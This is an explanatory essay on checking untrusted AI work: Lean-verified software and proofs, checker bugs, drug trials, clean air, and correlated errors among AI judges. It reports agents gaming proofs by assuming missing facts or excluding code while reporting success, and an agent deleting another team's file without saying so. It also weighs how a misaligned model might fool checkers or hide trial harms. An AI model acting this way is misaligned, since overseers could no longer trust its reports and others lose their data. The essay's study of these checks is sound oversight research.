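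Experts who guide AI agents can already do more than these scores suggest. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two researchers used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that students use. The system has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the underlying framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The agents wrote the proofs, but the researchers laid out the plan and were closely involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

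*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest figures on time and money. Philipp, who works for a German security company, had AI agents write encryption and communication software and prove properties of it. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI fees. One of them took about six hours to supervise, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. The AI route therefore took about a fortieth of the human time, or a twentieth if review and preparing the agents' instructions are counted. Philipp warns that this is a single comparison. For most of the modules, the proofs rule out errors such as reading beyond the end of a list, but they don't show that the module computes the right answer.

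### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by urgency. The specification requires that nobody on the output list comes before a more urgent patient. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nobody in the wrong place. The checker would accept a correct proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program drops every patient from the list. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the same patients as the input.

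One of Philipp's agents made a less obvious mistake in its version of SSH, a system for logging in securely to a remote computer. It swapped two inputs to the formula for making encryption keys. Every proof still passed, because the specification didn't cover that formula. The program even completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH. The mistake appeared only when the two programs tried to exchange their first encrypted message.

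Mathematicians have the same problem with theorem statements. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed.

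Some statements are short enough for an expert to check at a glance, but others depend on long definitions. At the time of the Xena post, one Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The post also describes an AI-written proof of a famous theorem that classifies certain symmetries, for which a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post calls the proof's existence the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. This is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes, because a random mistake would often make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence against a misaligned model, which could choose a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

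Even without any deception, a Lean proof may cover less than its reader assumes. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that only AI readers had compared the Lean statement of Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP theorem with the paper's. A person can make that comparison without understanding the proof, because it involves only the statement and its definitions.

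Agents also sometimes cheat. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove that its code was safe, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp caught this and forbade it, but the agent later excluded parts of the code from proof instead. It was probably just trying to clear the errors, but a model could use the same methods to hide a flaw deliberately.

### The trusted base

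A proof about software is only as good as the things it takes for granted:

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts only valid steps |
| Axioms | The statements it accepts without proof are consistent |
| Specification | It describes what people actually want |
| Compiler | It translates the code into machine instructions correctly |
| Hardware | The machine behaves as the proof assumes |

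Axioms are the easiest of these to check. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and an ordinary proof needs at most three standard ones. If an author has assumed the conclusion or left a gap, that assumption or gap appears on the list.

Careful engineers can also remove some parts of the base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to trust a compiler, because they proved their theorem about the machine code. They still relied on a mathematical description of the processor, and they found and fixed a bug in that description during the project. Philipp's proofs concern the source code, so a compiler error could invalidate them. The proofs also can't rule out timing leaks, where an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long a calculation takes.

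"Verified" can therefore mean less than people expect. The xv6 proof limits what may appear on the screen, but it would still hold if nothing ever appeared. It also doesn't prove that one program can't obtain another's private data, which the seL4 proofs do cover. An organisation choosing between the two systems would need to read their specifications.

### When the checker is wrong

Between July and September 2026, people found, with AI help, at least six flaws that could make Lean show a false proof as correct. One case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, nanoda, an independently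 written checker, also accepted it.

Kumar's proof exploited unrelated bugs in Lean and nanoda, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. On 28 July, another researcher reduced the Lean bug to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who could get one past the kernel could "prove" any statement. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after his report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

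GPT-5.6 Sol had helped find an earlier July bug, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the security company used GPT-5.6 in September to find a flaw outside the kernel that let Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the repairs and several extra safety checks. One of the three false proofs also got past nanoda, though a third checker, lean4lean, is thought not to have that flaw.

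OpenAI's three attacks all needed specially constructed input, so an honest mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. It recommends that a person write the theorem in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel outside that environment, and checks that it proves the theorem in the trusted file.

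### Could a superintelligence fool the checker?

In the discussion that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that even mathematical checks wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence. He expected it to exploit bugs in proof checkers, or weaknesses in human minds that would make people misunderstand what they were checking. His point about bugs gained support in summer 2026, when models far short of superintelligence helped find several, and one false proof got past two separate checkers.

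The obvious answer is to use more checkers, written by different people. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this for Claude's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that the checkers nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche all accepted it. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, but con-leche checked it in less than four minutes on a powerful machine. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, which might worry a suspicious reader, but he published the files and commands so that others could repeat the checks.

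Not everyone has the hardware to check a large proof. The Xena post describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a computer that ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a much larger machine. People who distrust a model's developer as well as the model need a machine that the developer doesn't control.

Extra checkers help most against an attacker of limited ability. Suppose a false proof has to fool three checkers whose flaws are unrelated. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1%. If a superintelligence has a 90% chance with each, it will fool all three 73% of the time, so the checkers also have to get better. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker written in Lean, which lets people prove things about the checker itself.

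People can also keep repairing their checkers and rerun a proof after an AI has handed it over, when the AI can no longer change it. Ruthenis overlooks this advantage. A false proof that passes today may fail next month, but this helps only if people can wait before relying on the result.

Human-written specifications are the best answer to the worry about human minds. If people state the theorem before the AI starts work, in a few lines and with familiar definitions, the AI has little opportunity to mislead them about its meaning. Mathlib, Lean's standard library, already contained a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, built on definitions that human experts had checked. When a specification runs to thousands of lines, people may ask an AI to write or explain it, which gives the AI an opportunity to mislead them again. Sonny built three tiny examples in *What "Lean-Verified" Means,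 and What It Does Not* with misleading definitions or types that passed every automated check. Only a person who read the definitions could catch the problems.

This answers Ruthenis for mathematics and for software with a short specification, at least until an AI can reliably defeat every available checker. But he was discussing whether people could verify that a superintelligence would keep its side of a deal, and this doesn't answer that. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will keep its promise" as a mathematical statement about the billions of numbers that make up a model, so the checkers can't verify it.

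Like any other check, a proof checker can't reveal what a model has held back. A misaligned model could also write a program that meets its specification but leaks passwords through its timing, which the specification doesn't cover.

### Living with a proof that nobody has read

Like Project Glasswing's patches, a verified program keeps working if every AI model goes offline, and its proof remains valid. Switching AI suppliers is also fairly easy. Philipp switched from OpenAI's agent to Anthropic's partway through, mainly to save money. He noticed no change in quality, because the same prover checked the work of both.

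Dependence on AI would become a problem when somebody needed to change the program. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of code, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider it a benefit that they don't have to inspect the proof. If a new feature broke part of it and no AI was available, people would have to repair an argument they had never read. They could use ordinary testing instead, as most programmers do now, but they would lose the guarantee for the new version. An organisation could reduce this dependence by keeping its verified programs small and making sure some of its staff can write proofs.

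### What nobody can write as a specification

Philipp's agents also built a messaging program with a graphical interface. Proofs could rule out some kinds of crash, but people had to judge whether the program looked acceptable and ran smoothly.

Most policy questions are like this. A government could prove that its benefits software pays every claimant exactly what the legal formula requires, but not that the formula is fair or that it will help people find work. People disagree about what is fair, and officials have to observe how claimants respond.

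In much of biology, people may agree on the goal but lack the rules they would need to prove that something meets it. An engineer can prove that a drug pump's software never requests more than the dose a doctor has set. But whether that dose is safe depends on how the patient's body reacts, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, so researchers have to test the drug on people.

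## Medicines and air filters designed with AI

Tests on cells, animals and patients can do for medicines some of what a proof checker does for software. The results depend on what the medicine does, whatever its designer wanted. People can therefore use designs from an AI they don't fully trust, although these tests take far longer than running a proof checker and can miss some harms.

### Proteins that stick to their targets

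Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body and blocking or activating it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Specialised biology models then chose the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and picked the most promising candidates. The laboratory company Onava made 322 of the designs and tested them against five targets.

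*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 proteins bound to the same target. The specialised model RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its original paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) had reported a higher rate, with 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) binding and Claude succeeding on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10–15%. The percentages don't show which model is better, because Claude operated specialised design tools while GPT-6.2 drew the shapes itself, and the two companies used different sets of targets.

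In a binding test, a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it sticks to the target. A success shows that the design works outside a computer. It doesn't show whether the protein also sticks to other things, survives in the body, has the desired effect or harms the patient, all of which oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists among the things still to be tested. Faisal adds that OpenAI published no figures for how tightly its proteins bind, which affects the dose a patient would need. Anthropic measured how tightly its proteins bind and found tight binders for at least six targets, but calls designing one "just the first step" towards a drug.

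The binding test can fail too. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target from its results because the protein clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, so nobody could tell which designs had worked.

Claude's design sessions lasted 24 or 48 hours. One of the two laboratories that tested the results checked 1,260 designs in just under three weeks, according to Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. If a specialist would have needed three weeks to design them, AI cuts the total from about six weeks to a little over three, and even instant design would save at most two more days.

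### An AI-designed drug in its final trial

Rentosertib has got much further. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein the drug should block and to design the molecule. The work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021.

In an early trial, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. Several patients had liver injuries. Each of the trial's four groups had about 18 people, too few to show reliably how well the drug works or how often it harms the liver.

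A Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, should answer both questions. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced it in July, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so it would come in late 2029 at the earliest, more than eight years after the design work ended. If the design work would have taken four years without AI, then AI cut the whole process from about twelve and a half years to ten, making it 1.25 times as fast.

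### More ideas than laboratories can test

Other scientists also find that testing limits how much AI helps them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

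AI mostly helps with desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but these scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT research plan, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. Google and OpenAI, whose employees worked on the two studies, sell AI to scientists.

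A longer backlog can be useful, because a laboratory that can test only ten ideas will probably learn more by picking the best ten of a hundred than the best ten of twelve. But if an AI ranks the hundred, the laboratory will test only the AI's top ten, and it would miss the best idea if the AI ranked it 60th, by mistake or on purpose.

### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021, the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, leads the work on vaccines. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had completed a large trial.

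Moderna's vaccine took slightly longer, and its dates show where the time went:

| Stage, in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|
| Choosing the design (11–13 January) | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial (to 16 March) | 63 |
| Early trials (to 27 July) | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its main result (to 16 November) | 112 |
| Final analysis and US authorisation (to 18 December) | 32 |
| Total | 342 |

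Researchers designed this vaccine in two days because they had studied related viruses for years and already knew which protein to use. If AI had designed it instantly, it would have saved only those two days. AI could save much more time with an unfamiliar virus, or by helping researchers design vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

AI can also shorten parts of the later stages. It can help plan production, find places where a trial would get results quickly, and draft the documents that regulators need. But factories still have to make and test the doses, and people's bodies have to respond to them. Moderna gave volunteers two doses four weeks apart and counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second. No volunteer could therefore contribute to the main result in the first 42 days, however fast the data analysis was.

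The large trial alone took more than 100 days, so the mission can't succeed just by speeding up the same steps. Its supporters want to do much of the work in advance by testing prototype vaccines, keeping factories and trial sites ready, and agreeing with regulators on what evidence they will need. People could then get the first doses based on safety and immune-response data, while trials continued to measure how well the vaccine protects them.

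Some of the speed would therefore come from acting on less evidence. That is easier to justify when a new vaccine changes one part of a thoroughly tested prototype. It would be much riskier with an entirely new molecule designed by an AI that people had reason to distrust.

### Why a trial doesn't depend on the designer's aims

Suppose a misaligned model designs a useless lung drug and writes a brilliant explanation of why it should work, which persuades a company to pay for a trial. Doctors give the drug to half the patients, chosen at random, and a placebo to the rest. Neither the doctors nor the patients know who has received which. The trial measures how much air each patient can breathe out, which the explanation can't change. If the drug does nothing, the two groups' lungs will probably decline at about the same rate.

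People still have to trust the random assignment, the measurements, the records and whoever compares the groups. These are more numerous and messier than the things they have to trust when using a proof checker, but none of them has to involve AI.

Comparing models can sometimes reveal a better drug that one model left out, which a trial can't do. In Anthropic's protein experiment, the stronger model, Mythos Preview, produced no designs that bound to one difficult target, while the weaker Opus 4.8 produced several. Anthropic doesn't know why, and nothing suggests that Mythos Preview held anything back. But a laboratory that used only Mythos Preview might have concluded that the target was too hard. Trying a second model is especially useful here because the laboratory can test both sets of designs instead of trusting either model.

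### Rare and delayed harms

Trials are much better at showing whether a drug works than at finding rare harms. In rentosertib's early trial, about 54 patients took the drug. If it seriously harmed one patient in 100, the trial had only a 42% chance of including even one such case. Vaccine trials are far larger, but one that vaccinates 20,000 people still has only an 18% chance of including a case of a harm that affects one in 100,000. AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one or two people per 100,000, and doctors discovered this only after millions had received it.

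Delayed harms are even harder to detect. Doctors gave the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women for about three decades before researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare cancer in some of their daughters. A trial of ordinary length would have ended before these cancers appeared.

A misaligned model could in principle choose a drug whose harms would appear after the trial. To do this deliberately, it would have to predict effects in the human body that experts can't predict. Current models seem far from this, since most of their designs don't bind to the intended target. But the biological skill that makes AI more useful for finding medicines also makes this danger more realistic.

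Health services can reduce the danger by continuing to track patients after approval, and by introducing a drug gradually when the disease allows it. In a fast pandemic, they might have to vaccinate hundreds of millions of people before a delayed harm could appear. If the vaccines came from several independent designers, one hidden fault would be less likely to affect everyone.

### When AI also helps to run the trial

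A trial offers less protection if the AI that designed the drug also designs the trial. The AI could, for example, propose excluding patients with weak livers, or stopping at six months when the harm usually begins at nine. Either choice could be reasonably justified, since companies often exclude frail patients and shorter trials cost less. Someone who understands the disease has to ask which patients are excluded and whether the trial is long enough.

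AI that analyses the data can hide harms differently, for example by sorting 40 reports of liver trouble into "fatigue", "nausea" and "abnormal blood test", so that no category looks alarming. The drug's effect on breathing is easier to check, because a statistician can recalculate it from the original measurements with a short program. Companies can make this check more useful by publishing their analysis plan before the results come in, so that nobody can later choose a comparison that favours the drug.

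Regulators are using AI too. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. The following month, CNN reported that employees had complained that it invented studies. A reviewer can catch an invented study by searching for it, but a search won't reveal a side effect that the summary omits. If the company and the regulator use related models, both might miss the same pattern. To guard against this, the regulator can have people read a random sample of the original patient reports and all reports of deaths.

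If all AI models disappeared, approved drugs would still work and factories could still make them, but researchers would find new drugs more slowly. Researchers may also lose access to a single model when they need it. Anthropic already blocks protein design in the public version of Fable 5 because people could misuse it, and a laboratory that had planned its outbreak response around such a model would need another way to work.

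### Air filters and germicidal lamps

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps reduce the amount of live virus in indoor air. These passive defences protect people who do nothing and may not know there is an outbreak. They need electricity and maintenance, but no AI. Engineers developed high-efficiency filters in the 1940s.

They also require little trust. An ordinary filter traps particles by their size and movement, whatever they contain, so the commenter Viliam's worry about a filter that lets one chosen virus through doesn't apply to it. A technician can test the filter with harmless particles and measure a lamp's output with a light meter. The worry applies more to a sensor that has to recognise particular viruses, because its makers could leave one off its list.

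### Could clean air stop measles?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Quickly telling infected people to quarantine would cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening the immune defences of the nose and lungs by another factor of 1.5. He says the combined factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5) would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

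Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. The 18-fold reduction implied by Buterin's figures would lower that to between 0.67 and 1. An outbreak shrinks if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so measles would die out at the lower end of that range and hold steady at the upper end. With a tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's overall range, each person with measles would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and the disease would spread.

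He presents the three factors as rough guesses and cites no measurements for them. The factor of 3 depends on people learning within hours that they're infected, before they cause most of the infections they otherwise would, and then staying away from others. But many people can't afford to miss work or have nowhere to isolate. The factor of 1.5 depends on treatments that health services don't yet routinely offer. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

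The factor of 4 depends heavily on where people catch the disease. If clean air cuts infections fourfold in treated buildings, and a share *f* of infections would otherwise happen there, the fraction that remains is (1 − *f*) + *f*/4. With the other two factors unchanged, measles would spread as follows:

| Share of infections that would occur in treated buildings | Overall reduction from clean air | New measles cases per case |
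|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 times | 0.67–1.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 0.87–1.3 |
| 75% | 2.3 times | 1.2–1.75 |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.7–2.5 |

If a quarter of infections happen in untreated homes, buses and bars, perfectly clean air everywhere else can reduce the total by at most a factor of 4. Measles is an unusually hard test, though. For a disease whose carriers each infect two people, any reduction greater than twofold is enough to make an outbreak shrink. Clean air alone could achieve that if treated buildings accounted for more than two-thirds of infections.

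### What experiments have found

A fourfold reduction is realistic in a well-equipped room. In *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* (2009), Escombe and colleagues piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals when the air was untreated and 9.5% when the ward's ultraviolet lamps were on, a 3.7-fold difference. The animals breathed only air from that ward, so they couldn't catch the disease elsewhere.

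People move around, and results for them vary much more. *The Environmental Control of Epidemic Contagion* (Wells, Wells and Wilder, 1942) reported that measles infected 53.6% of susceptible pupils in ordinary Philadelphia classrooms but 13.3% in classrooms with lamps, again about a fourfold difference. A later trial in rural New York schools found no clear overall benefit, possibly because the children also shared crowded buses.

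A recent trial in four Australian care homes put lamps only in communal areas. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) reported about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance. A secondary analysis put the reduction at about 12%. Residents could still infect one another in bedrooms and through close contact with staff. These experiments involved different diseases and buildings, but they fit the pattern in the table. Lamps can work very well in a room and still do little for people who catch the disease elsewhere.

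Few places come close to the coverage that Buterin's estimate depends on. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed public schools about their ventilation in early 2022, two years into the pandemic, when large federal grants were available. About 39% had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems, and 28% used high-efficiency filters in classrooms. Germicidal lamps are still used mostly in specialist settings such as hospitals and tuberculosis clinics.

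AI could help identify the rooms that most need equipment, but better designs won't remove the main obstacles. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard in 2023 for how much clean air buildings need when the risk of infection is high, but owners can ignore it unless local law requires it. A restaurant owner who installs filters pays the whole bill, while much of the benefit goes to people the customers would otherwise have infected later.

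## Using a second AI to check the first

A minister cannot use a proof checker to find out whether a memo about train brakes leaves out a better option, and a trial of every policy would take years. People often propose having a second AI check this kind of advice. That is quick and cheap, but how much it helps depends on whether the second AI makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a set of documents. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the faults get past both. But if the second checker misses 60% of the faults the first one misses, 6% get past both. Adding the second checker then reduces missed faults by 40%, while someone who assumed the misses were unrelated would expect a 90% reduction.

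Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both cases. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, both miss the same error 1% + 9% × r of the time, where r is the correlation between their misses. This gives 1% if the misses are unrelated (r = 0) and 10% if they are identical (r = 1). The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

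### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 349 models gave to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and the answers 71 models gave to about 14,000. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

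Unlike the 60% in the example above, this 60% is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and model B also gets 12 of those 20 wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the 12, they agree on about seven. Someone who compares their answers will see a disagreement on about 13 of A's mistakes and no warning on the other seven.

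When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Company names can be a poor guide to whether two models will make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

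They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs. In a simulation where 20 firms each used one of these models and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the models' ratings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the others had little to gain from applying to a firm that used a different AI.

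Simple agreement between models can be misleading, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 81.3% of the questions. If they agree on 90%, that is 8.7 percentage points more, out of a possible 18.7, so their similarity is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues' full version of this measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

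"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

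### Tests on newer models

These results have held up on more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, the same as in the 6% example. Each made only about 30 errors, so the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.42 and 0.68. The average correlation was 0.20 for five small open-weight models, which were right 66% of the time.

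Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine somewhat older models from seven developers and got 2.2, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. The questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion.

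Adding many more models doesn't eliminate shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The answer key may be wrong on a few of those, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer on the rest.

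Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they expect. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on them together even if they have nothing else in common. This helps explain shared errors, but it matters less to someone relying on a second model's opinion, who misses the mistake whatever caused it.

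Agreement can still be strong evidence when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to only six of 198 science questions, and its case study counts four of those as genuine shared mistakes. In one, all four models calculated an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

Forecasting is closer to policy advice, and the results there are worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, but the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically only 0.1–0.3.

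### Why models share mistakes

Nobody has fully explained why different AI models' errors overlap. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake repeated on many websites can end up in all the models. Developers also use similar methods, which is why Demski doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would help. Hossain and colleagues tested one common method, which rewards a model for preferred answers, on three small models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that method alone probably isn't the cause.

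Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which is called *distillation*. If the older model's answers wrongly describe a drug as safe in pregnancy, the newer model may learn the same mistake.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and use them to train a "student", which started as the same model. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, though the word never appears in its training lists.

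Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt: one student model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those in its training, but in at most 20% when they didn't. The effect is therefore a reason not to assume that filtered data is harmless, but it is weak evidence that a company's model would pick up hidden aims from a competitor's. Ordinary mistakes, however, can spread through distillation without any hidden signal.

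### The dispute over copied models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

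China's embassy in Washington had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A Reuters investigation, republished by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

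The dispute bears on how independent a foreign model is. Z.ai made GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate OpenAI's agents. If Z.ai trained it partly on American models' answers, it may share some of their blind spots. It may share some even if Z.ai didn't, because Chinese and American models also learn from much of the same text. Neither the accusation nor a denial would show how many they share. Comparing the models' mistakes on questions with known answers would be more useful, and anyone can do that without knowing how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2.

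### Models that behave differently

Models can share many factual mistakes and still behave very differently on work tasks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

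The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, including two that come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
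| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
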